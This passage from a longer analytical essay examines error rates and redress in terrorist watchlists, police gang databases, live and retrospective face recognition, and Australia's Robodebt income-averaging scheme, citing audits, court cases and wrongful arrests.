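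PERC (2013) accepts that errors can cause people significant difficulties, and says its study was meant to measure how often they occur. Turner and colleagues make a good case against judging the bureaus only by the share of files with an error. If ten lenders each have a mistake in their records for 1 percent of people, a bureau that copies all ten perfectly will have an error in nearly 10 percent of its files. They also warn that strict reporting rules might lead some lenders to stop supplying data, which would make scores less useful and could hurt people who need a record of paying on time.

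That is a reason to be careful about new duties for every small lender, but it doesn't justify matching people to a terrorist list without using a birth date the company already has, or asking a debt collector to verify a debt by rereading its own file. The bureaus could fix both problems without collecting more data from lenders. Under the right to dispute, much of this work falls to consumers, who must first notice the error. In 2010 and 2011, no more than about 44 million of the 200 million people with credit files saw theirs each year.

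## Terrorist watchlists and police gang databases

Entries on terrorist watchlists and in police gang databases are harder to check than entries in a credit report. Someone can confirm a reported debt with the creditor, but a watchlist or gang database entry records a suspicion about what a person may do or whom they are loyal to. If a listed man never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along, or the extra attention may have stopped him. Auditors therefore mostly test whether an entry agrees with the file behind it and follows the agency's own rules, though an entry can pass both tests and still describe someone who was never a danger.

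### How a name reaches the watchlist

Before 2003, federal agencies kept at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. That year, President Bush ordered the creation of the Terrorist Screening Center to combine them. The FBI, which runs the center, renamed it the Threat Screening Center in 2025.

According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement nominate people for the watchlist. Nominations involving international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger classified database, while the FBI handles those involving domestic terrorism. The screening center then accepts or rejects each name. The classified database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*.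 The watchlist drawn from it includes more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. Both counts come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, as described in Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

The usual standard for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged, is engaging, or intends to engage in terrorism. Under the government's 2013 rulebook, which The Intercept published in 2014, officials did not need concrete facts to meet this standard. To be placed on the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, a person must also pose a threat to aircraft or certain other targets, or be able to carry out a violent attack. Another subset includes people who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have some connection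 to a suspect. They can lose benefits such as faster airport screening.

The screening center rejected about 1 percent of nearly 469,000 nominations in 2013, according to court filings that the Associated Press reported in 2014. The nominating agencies may already have weeded out their weakest cases, but the figure gives little reason to think that the final check is strict.

Officials at many agencies then consult the list when they issue passports and visas, grant security clearances and check gun buyers. A police officer who stops a listed driver gets an alert to approach with caution and call the center. The FBI tells officers not to reveal the alert to the driver. In another report, GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently state and local police report these encounters.

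A nominating agency can ask the center that maintains the watchlist to remove someone when the information against them proves wrong or their circumstances change. The center is also supposed to review Americans' entries twice a year. GAO recommended that the center start monitoring whether it does these reviews on time, and that the National Counterterrorism Center review the Americans it has nominated every year.

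### The inspector general's audits

The center's first audit appeared in June 2005. JURIST's *Terrorist watchlist report [US DOJ]* (2005) summarises its main findings: the list left out some names and mischaracterised the danger posed by nearly 32,000 suspects whom it had not marked for significant security action. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) explains that one omission could let a suspected terrorist get a visa, enter the country or pass through a traffic stop unnoticed. On the day the audit came out, the center's director, Donna Bucella, nevertheless said in a statement released by the FBI (2005) that the database was up to date and contained every known or suspected terrorist.

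Two years later, the inspector general found better procedures but similar problems. Auditors examined 105 records and found that 38 percent had errors or inconsistencies that the center's own quality checks had missed, according to Infowarrior's *DOJ Report*, a press account circulated on a mailing list. Even if the auditors chose the records at random, a sample this small has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points either way. The error rate also doesn't show how many listed people were innocent, since a record with the wrong birth date may still belong to a dangerous person. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the list also contained more than 6,000 duplicate records.

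The same audit found that the border officers, visa staff and police who relied on the list could not see 20 records of known or suspected terrorists. The center stored the watchlist in two linked databases that should have matched, but early checks found that they differed by 18 to 38 records. *Watch list hobbled by data errors* (Route Fifty, 2007) reports that center staff later told the auditors about 2,682 records that no frontline screening database was receiving. Some of these may not have belonged on the list, but if one was the only record of a dangerous person, an officer checking that person's passport would have found no match.

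The center was adding about 20,000 records a month to a list of more than 700,000, so checking every one would have been difficult. That total counts records, and a person with several aliases could have several, so it can't be compared directly with today's million people. There have been later omissions too. According to Biometric Update, the Homeland Security inspector general reported that in 2022 border officials released into the United States a noncitizen who later turned out to be on the watchlist. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the 2005 audit had warned about this kind of failure.

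### A form filled in backwards

In January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to board a flight in San Francisco. She was using a wheelchair after surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because her name was on the No Fly List.

The cause was a mistake an FBI agent had made on a form two months earlier. The form asked him to mark the lists on which Ibrahim should *not* appear. He instead marked the lists he wanted her on and left the No Fly box blank, which put her on the No Fly List. He learned of his mistake nearly nine years later, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath.

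The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa later that month, and she could not return to the United States even for her trial. The government fought her lawsuit for years, often by arguing that the relevant information was secret. At the trial in December 2013, it conceded that she was not a threat to national security. Judge William Alsup ruled in her favour the next month in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, and compared an entry like hers to "a bad credit report that will never go away".

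The agent knew which lists he had meant to choose, so sending him a plain-English copy of the completed form might have been enough to show him this mistake. Finding it did not require anyone to decide whether Ibrahim was dangerous. The same check would not help someone whom an agent had listed deliberately on weak evidence.

### Challenging a watchlist entry

Travellers who think the watchlist is causing them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's redress program, which does not normally tell them whether they are on the list. GAO found that U.S. citizens and permanent residents sent in about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 were related to the watchlist. Most of the others had causes such as random selection for a search.

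| Outcome of the 289 watchlist inquiries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change in status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive subset | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 entries left after excluding the 21 people who were never on the list, officials removed or downgraded 97, or 36 percent. That isn't an error rate for the whole watchlist, because people with weak entries may be more likely to complain, and officials may remove someone whose entry was reasonable when they made it. The 59 percent doesn't establish that those entries were right either, because the agencies that had listed these people also took part in the reviews. Few entries were reviewed at all, since even if every inquiry came from a different person, the 268 would be less than one in twenty of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list.

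In 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the secrecy of the redress process for the No Fly List violated the Constitution. As a result, the government now tells Americans who have been refused a flight whether they are on the list if they ask, and gives reasons when it thinks it can do so safely. They can submit evidence and then appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration. An appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019, though it doesn't guarantee people the evidence against them or a live hearing. Nine people asked for more information during the period GAO studied, and by the end of it officials had downgraded one of them and were still considering the other eight.

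People on other parts of the watchlist have fewer legal protections. In 2019, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the list violated the due process rights of 23 Americans who had suffered repeated searches and delays. An appeals court reversed that decision in *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), holding that these burdens were not serious enough to require the protections the plaintiffs sought.

The government can try to end a watchlist lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. He alleges that FBI agents questioned him there about his mosque in Oregon and offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government removed him from the list in 2016, told the court it would not relist him "based on the currently available information", and argued that the court had nothing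 left to decide.

In March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *FBI v. Fikre* that removing Yonas Fikre from the No Fly List had not made his lawsuit moot. The government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The ruling let his case continue but did not decide whether his allegations were true or his listing lawful. It makes it harder for the government to avoid judgment by quietly removing someone from the list, but it sets no standard for the evidence officials need before they list someone.

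Outside scrutiny has weakened since then. Days after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its 2025 report, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Seven months later, agencies had carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations for improving nominations and redress. A House bill reproduced by Bill Sponsor would require Homeland Security to check each of its initial nominations for errors and audit its nominations of Americans every year. Another bill, introduced in December 2025, would require annual reports to Congress on Americans on the watchlist, but congress.wiki (2025) shows no progress since its introduction.

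### How police label gang members

The FBI form that caused Ibrahim's trouble belonged to the Violent Gang and Terrorist Organizations File, which police could search through the bureau's national computer network. Gangs and terrorist groups rarely publish lists of their members, so membership in either is hard to confirm. But gang entries usually begin with a local officer on the street.

In California, officers filled in a card after stopping or arresting someone, and staff copied the details into CalGang, a database that police across the state could search. The person normally had to meet two criteria from a list that included gang tattoos, gang clothing, visits to a gang's territory and contact with known members. Admitting gang membership in jail was enough by itself. If Pruitt's arrest outside the bar had taken place in a gang's territory and one of the people fighting had been a member,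 she might have met two criteria without knowing anyone there. Entries were supposed to expire after five years unless police added new evidence.

The California State Auditor reviewed the database in 2016, when it held more than 150,000 people. Auditors checked the evidence for 100 people entered by four police agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for listing 13 of them, and for 131 of the 563 criteria (23 percent) they said the 100 people met. The second rate is higher because someone with an unsupported criterion could still qualify on the others. Four agencies can't represent the whole state, but 13 percent is a high rate of unsupported listings given how little the rule required.

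A computer should easily have caught some of the errors. The auditor found 42 people whose recorded birth dates, probably mistyped, made them less than a year old when police entered them. The database recorded 28 of them as having admitted to being gang members. More than 600 people's records had expiry dates beyond the five-year limit, many of them over a century away. Such an error could keep someone entered as a teenager labeled a gang member for life.

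Chicago had even fewer safeguards. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that police had recorded 134,242 people as gang members on arrest cards since 1997. Gang information was spread across at least 18 forms and systems, so there was no single "gang database" to correct. Officers did not have to give sufficient evidence for a label, and the department had no adequate way to remove old ones. Black and Latino people made up 95 percent of those labelled. The department had no reliable way to find out how many labels were wrong, and the 95 percent figure alone doesn't show this, since gang membership may vary between groups.

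More than 500 outside agencies could see Chicago's gang information, and immigration agencies had searched it more than 32,000 times in about ten years. In 2017, immigration agents raided the home of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom police had listed as a member of two rival gangs. Anyone reading both entries could have noticed the contradiction. The city later acknowledged in a settlement that it could not support the gang label.

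### What happened to CalGang, Chicago's records and the Gangs Matrix

A 2017 California law moved control of CalGang to the state Justice Department and restricted the database's use for immigration enforcement. In early 2020, the Los Angeles police disclosed that they were investigating officers suspected of falsely recording people as gang members. The police stopped using CalGang that summer, and the attorney general blocked other agencies from using the records they had entered, which made up about a quarter of the database. The 2016 auditors had checked whether officers' cards supported the entries, so they would not have caught an officer who made up the information on a card.

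Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that the police had made little progress. Two years later, a civilian oversight commission voted to end the department's use of the gang database and its planned replacement.

London's police created the Gangs Matrix after riots in 2011. They used it to score people by their perceived risk of committing or suffering violence, and marked them red, amber or green. In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish offenders from victims of gang crime. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from the matrix, so removal did not always end the monitoring. A council in east London had also sent 44 recipients an unredacted copy of the matrix, naming 203 people. Photographs of it later reached rival gang members through Snapchat.

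The police settled a legal challenge in 2022 by accepting that they had run the matrix unlawfully and breached people's right to a private life. In 2024 they replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which they say concentrates on the most violent offenders. A ranking based on recorded violence should be easier to check than a claim of gang membership, though the records can also be wrong.

### Gang labels and deportation since 2025

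In March 2025, President Trump invoked the 1798 Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans whom officials considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. On 15 March, the government flew more than 230 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, over half of them under the Act and the rest under ordinary immigration law.

Immigration officers used a checklist, which became public in court, to decide who was a gang member. Eight points were normally enough. Officers gave four points for tattoos they thought showed loyalty to the gang, and another four for clothing or logos that they thought did so. If all the points came from symbols or associations, officers were supposed to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer, but the decision stayed with the agency. The checklist gave no error rate, so nobody could tell from a score of eight how likely a man was to belong to the gang.

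The courts have mostly ruled on procedure. In April 2025, the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Act must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal before a judge. The next month, it found that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to object, was inadequate. In June, and again in December, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the government had denied due process to the men it sent to El Salvador under the Act. In the June ruling, he cited significant evidence that many had no connection to the gang, but he did not hold a trial on each man's membership. By December, El Salvador had released the men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

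Most claims about individual prisoners remain allegations. Andry Hernández Romero, a makeup artist, said his crown tattoos honoured his parents and had nothing to do with a gang. A lawyer for Frengel Reyes Mota said the government's file on him contained another person's surname and two different identification numbers. Researchers who study Tren de Aragua told the courts that it has no characteristic tattoos. If they are right, tattoos would add points without distinguishing members from other Venezuelans. The government said it had examined each case carefully and did not rely on tattoos alone.

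Robert Cerna, an immigration official, acknowledged in a court statement that many of the deported men had no criminal record in the United States, but argued that "the lack of specific information about each individual actually highlights the risk they pose." A clean record can't prove innocence, because some gang members avoid the police. But if a criminal record and the lack of one are both evidence of danger, nothing in a man's record could count in his favour.

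The case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia shows how hard it is, even in court, to settle whether a gang label is reliable. A Maryland police officer recorded him as a member of the gang MS-13 in 2019, citing his Chicago Bulls clothing and a confidential informant. An immigration judge found this evidence sufficient to deny him bail, and an appeals board agreed. In 2025, the government deported him to El Salvador despite an order forbidding it, and admitted that the deportation was an error. Federal judge Paula Xinis then reviewed the same evidence and dismissed it as a hat, a hoodie and a vague, uncorroborated claim from the informant. The government still calls him a member, which he denies, and no court has found after a full trial that he was one.

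### The case for secrecy and weak evidence

Agencies have good reasons for watchlisting people before they can prove a suspicion. In November 2009, a Nigerian banker warned American officials about his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. They put the son in the classified terrorist database but decided they had too little information to watchlist him. On Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. Officials later loosened the rules so that a single credible tip could be enough to watchlist someone.

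A low standard of evidence would have helped in that case, but not with the failures described in the 2007 audit, because officials had already accepted those suspects and a technical fault kept their records from the people doing the screening. Adding names can make such faults harder to find, because the same staff have more records to check. The trade-off between missing terrorists and listing innocent people is therefore only part of the problem. The center could have reduced both kinds of error by checking its exports and correcting its records.

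The center normally identifies people by matching them to its own list, so a match shows that the list reached the right officer but doesn't show that the person was a terrorist. This limits the value of a figure that the center's defenders can cite. Leonard Boyle, its director in 2007, told The Washington Times (2007) that it had detected more than 40,000 people trying to enter the country who were known terrorists or associated with terrorist groups. A better measure would be how often searches and questioning turned up new evidence about listed travellers, compared with similar travellers who weren't listed.

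Police similarly say they need gang files to know who might take revenge after a shooting. A 2018 review by the London mayor's office found that people tended to offend less after police added them to the Gangs Matrix. Police attention may have caused the drop, but police add people when their recent offending is high, and some of them would have offended less anyway.

According to GAO, the government keeps watchlist status secret because a suspect who learns he is listed could change his behaviour, destroy evidence or work out who informed on him. This reason is convincing for someone who does not know that anyone is watching him, but less convincing for a traveller whom officials have already turned away at the gate or searched on every trip, because he will guess that he is listed. The government also already confirms their status to some Americans on the No Fly List, which is supposed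 to contain the most dangerous people.

The reasons for a listing are more sensitive, since even a summary can identify an informant. But a judge or an independent lawyer with security clearance could examine them without showing them to the suspect. Ibrahim's experience weakens the case for withholding so much, because the main fact kept secret was that an agent had filled out a form incorrectly.

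### Two ways off a list

California's rules for gang databases, which it rewrote after the 2016 audit, give people considerably more than the watchlist does.

| | Terrorist watchlist | California gang databases since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually none. Americans refused a flight can ask whether they are on the No Fly List. | Police must write to the person before adding them, unless this would endanger an investigation or a child. |
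| Access to evidence | Reasons for a No Fly listing where the government thinks it can give them. | The notice must explain the basis for the label. |
| Independent review | The agencies review their own entries. Courts can hear lawsuits, but the government may withhold evidence. | After police refuse to remove someone, a judge can order removal unless police have clear and convincing evidence. |
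| Correction of copies | The center updates the lists it sends to screening agencies. Their own notes and the source records may need separate changes. | Removal changes the shared database, but does not recall printouts or details copied into other files. |

A right to notice helps only if police send the notices. California had required police to notify children and their parents since 2014, but the 2016 audit found that two police departments had not done so properly for more than 70 percent of the 129 juvenile records it reviewed. The gang rules also cover fewer risks to the public, so they can't simply be applied to terrorist watchlists. But under the California procedure police must defend a label with evidence, while travellers on a watchlist must often argue against reasons they have never seen.

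Copied records are a weakness of both systems. If the screening center confirms that a traveller is not the person on the watchlist, border officials can add a note to their computer system so that she isn't stopped again. Airport officials can put her on a separate list of cleared people, but this helps her only if she enters a redress number correctly whenever she books a flight. These measures are a reasonable fix for mistaken identity, since the original record may be accurate. If the record is wrong, someone has to correct it at the source and find everyone who received a copy. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center set deadlines for changing or removing Americans' source records.

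Judge Alsup ordered the government to trace the 2004 mistake about Ibrahim through its databases and correct or delete it wherever it appeared. Ibrahim litigated for eight years to get the order, and her lawyers asked for more than $3.6 million in fees.

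## Searching crowds and photo files for rare targets

A watchlist is useful to police only if someone recognises the people on it. Border officers can check passports against the list, but police using a camera on a shopping street can compare only faces, and almost none of those faces belong to anyone they want.

### A million people and 100 targets

Precision, or how often a flag is correct, depends on the base rate of targets, *b*, and on two properties of the system. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of targets that it flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else that it flags. The formula is:

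precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and 100 of them are targets. The system flags 90 percent of the targets and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It finds 90 targets but also flags about 1,000 other people, so its precision (the share of flagged people who are targets) is about 8 percent. Detecting every target would raise precision only to 9 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million instead would leave about one false flag and raise precision to 99 percent.

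| Targets per million people | Precision if the system flags 0.1% of others | Precision if it flags one in a million others |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 8% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 47% |

As a rough rule, most flags are wrong when *f* is larger than *b* × *d*. Better AI can therefore make a useless search reliable if it brings the false-positive rate well below that level. But when only one person in a million is a target, slightly more than half of the flags from even the better system in the table are wrong.

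Whether AI can reduce false positives this much depends on what it is looking for. Two photographs of the same person usually have enough in common for an algorithm to match them. A future terrorist's travel and phone records may look just like those of thousands of people who will never attack anyone. If so, no algorithm could identify the terrorist from those records alone. Such a low error rate would also be hard to confirm. An agency would have to test about three million innocent people without falsely flagging any of them to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million.

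### From a photograph to an alert

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) explains the technology. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms. Software finds the face in an image, and a neural network converts it into a set of numbers called a template. Comparing two templates produces a similarity score.

A one-to-one check compares a face with a single photo, such as the one in a traveller's passport. Detectives, and now immigration officers, also search files of many people's photos to identify an unknown face. Police systems have traditionally returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, ranked by score. Live scanning, which police use in London and Xinjiang, compares each passer-by's face with a watchlist and alerts officers only if a score reaches a set threshold.

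As in record linkage, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the file always returns the wrong people. Even if the person is in the file, a search that returns eight different people returns at least seven wrong ones.

A larger file also gives the system more chances to make a mistake. In one of NIST's examples, an algorithm has a one in 100,000 chance of confusing any two women. If police search a file of 20,000 women for one who isn't in it, the chance of at least one false match is about 18 percent. Some algorithms are designed differently, and their chance of a false match doesn't rise as the file grows.

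### What NIST's tests measure

The best algorithms are very accurate with good photos. In 2023, one from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in the latest mugshot tests and made over 40 percent fewer errors than with its 2025 entry in a test matching visa and border photos. The company is describing its own results, but they fit the long trend of improvement that Grother reports.

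Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a file with photos of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms returned it as the top match even when the search photo was a full profile taken ten years later. He says a leading algorithm will find the right person every time if the search image is decent and the file contains a reasonably recent photo of that person, except when there are problems such as twins or covered faces.

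Police often lack these conditions. One algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of young women when their file photos were ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. When images are very small and blurry, algorithms can also give high similarity scores to two different people, so a bad photo can lead police to the wrong person as well as make them miss the right one.

False positive rates differ between demographic groups even when the photos are good. With one algorithm, NIST found that the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. The file contained over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. It contained fewer West African women than East European women, so their higher rate can't be explained by the number of photos.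 With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to the system a particular police force has bought.

NIST's rates can't be compared directly with those that police publish, because they have different denominators.

| Rate | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| NIST miss rate | Searches that fail to return the right person | Searches for people in the file |
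| NIST false-positive rate | Searches that return anyone above the threshold | Searches for people not in the file |
| London's false-alert rate | False alerts | All faces scanned |
| Share of alerts that are false | False alerts | All alerts |

NIST ranked one-to-many algorithms by their miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate of three per thousand searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. At that rate, scanning three million people in London would produce about 9,000 false alerts. London's actual count is far lower, presumably because its watchlist is much smaller than NIST's file and its threshold is higher. A higher threshold would also make the system miss more people, so the low miss rates in NIST's ranking may not apply on the street.

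### London's live cameras

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the rate as 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. The deployments also led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 1 percent of alerts were false, close to the share for the better system in the worked example.

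The British Transport Police had a similar false-alert rate but much lower precision. They scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it is about what we would expect at the Metropolitan Police's rate. Precision was zero because the only alert was false. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or the cameras missed them.

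Police defend live scanning mainly by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and domestic abuse, and 12 false alerts in 2025. By October 2025, police had made just over 1,400 of these arrests and had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. An officer could hardly have picked most of these people out of a crowd from memory. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, disputes that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals.

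Police also credit fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of use. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same period a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, which might have fallen anyway. Testing that would require a comparison with similar areas without cameras.

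The low number of false alerts shows that the system rarely mistakes a passer-by for someone on the watchlist. This matters to people who would otherwise be wrongly flagged, and it contradicts the claim that live scanning must overwhelm police with false alarms. But the number doesn't measure how many wanted people walked past undetected. A system that never raised an alert would miss all of them and still have no false alerts. Police could measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

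A correct match doesn't show that the watchlist is right. If a judge had cancelled Joan Pruitt's warrant but her photo was still on the list, an alert would correctly identify her, but officers might arrest her by mistake. A motion put to the London Assembly in July 2026 cited 12 false alerts and "no false arrests", but the number of false alerts can't establish that there were no false arrests.

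Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said this was a very small sample and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If one in five had been Black and every passer-by had been equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people would have been less than one in 10,000. If two in five had been Black, the chance would have been about one in 80. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also cause such an imbalance, even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone.

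### How Robert Dillon became a suspect

Detectives searching a photo file face a different risk, because the search may return candidates even when the right person is not in the file. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police eventually charged Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away. The following account relies largely on his lawsuit, which is still undecided.

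An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a screen instead of taking a copy. The suspect's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the investigator, Scott O'Connell, first compared the photos with jail and sex offender records and found no match. A search of a face-recognition system run by the Pinellas County sheriff then returned a list of possible matches that included Dillon.

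The police report said the software had identified Dillon with 93 percent confidence. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, though a reader could easily take this one to mean a 7 percent chance that he was the wrong man. Each company chooses its own scale. The score also can't show whether the real culprit was in the file.

O'Connell checked licence plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. This was only weak evidence of innocence, since Dillon could have come in another car. But the restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and the man was collecting an order placed in advance, which might have been traced to an account or a payment card. According to the lawsuit, police never asked McDonald's for records of the order.

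Police then showed a witness a set of photos, and the witness picked Dillon. The lawsuit's explanation, as described in Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*, is that the software had chosen Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, while police had chosen the other photos only to be broadly similar. An innocent candidate would therefore probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

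The witness's choice and the match were based on the same resemblance, so the choice didn't independently confirm the match. Evidence about where Dillon was that night would have been a much better test.

Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes the complaint's allegation that O'Connell omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour from his application for an arrest warrant. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. He pleaded not guilty to luring or enticing a child, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the alleged offence.

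### The known wrongful arrests

By June 2026, American police were known to have made at least 15 wrongful arrests after incorrect face-recognition results, according to Common Dreams. A January 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* put the number at eight or more. Part of the increase comes from older arrests that became public later, such as Kimberlee Williams's in 2021, so the count doesn't show that mistakes nearly doubled in 18 months.

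The true number is probably higher. The AI Incident Database lists a 2024 Washington Post investigation, which found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after a face search and that many of them never learned of the search because police seldom disclose it. Most of those arrests may have been correct. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 cases without knowing how many searches police ran and what happened after each.

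Most of the known victims are Black, although Dillon is white. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her lawsuit accuses a detective of seeking a warrant without corroborating the match, although local policies barred officers from relying on face recognition alone.

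A federal judge in Kentucky has treated this as a constitutional matter. In November 2026, he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. He ruled that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling should help people in Osorio's position, but it might not have protected Dillon, because police could have cited the witness as corroboration.

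Police would also need a reason besides the face search to suspect someone before putting them in a line-up. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation representing Dillon, says that line-ups built around face-search results contributed to three wrongful arrests in Detroit. The city's police have since adopted stricter rules, partly through a 2024 legal settlement. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that they now run 91 percent fewer face searches than in 2023. That should mean fewer mistaken arrests, though the drop doesn't show whether the remaining searches are more accurate.

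## Automated accusations of debt and fraud

Florida prosecutors would have had to convict Robert Dillon in court before they could punish him. A government agency that thinks someone owes it money can often collect it without going to court, by sending a bill and then taking the money from the person's wages, tax refund or future benefits.

An automated demand for repayment may start when two records disagree, such as the income a person reported to a welfare office and the income an employer reported to the tax office. There can be innocent reasons for the difference, and an agency that has to prove its case must rule them out before it asks for money. If the agency can presume a debt instead, a computer can calculate the amount and send a letter, and anyone who doesn't reply or can't find the right papers owes that amount.

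### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services started an automated debt recovery scheme in 2015. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, pursued supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If the department had no fortnightly figures, its computer divided the annual total by 26.

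Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no income. The computer divides the tax office's total for her, $26,000, by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight. Suppose also, to keep the rules simple, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. Someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to $150, so the computer calculates that the department overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

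Her yearly income was correct, and so was the division. But a second woman could have earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights and hidden her wages. She would have the same yearly income in her tax records and the same benefit history, but would really owe $5,850. The department could not distinguish the two women from its data, so it had to find out when each had worked.

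Averaging is most misleading for people whose earnings vary. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, who may work full-time for part of a tax year and study for the rest. Payslips could correct the mistake, but someone who got a letter in 2016 about the 2010–11 year needed payslips that were at least five years old.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly $4,000 each. Some of them may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not establish how much, if anything, they owed.

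Officials had several warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would probably need a change in the law. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, raised the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep using the method on everyone else.

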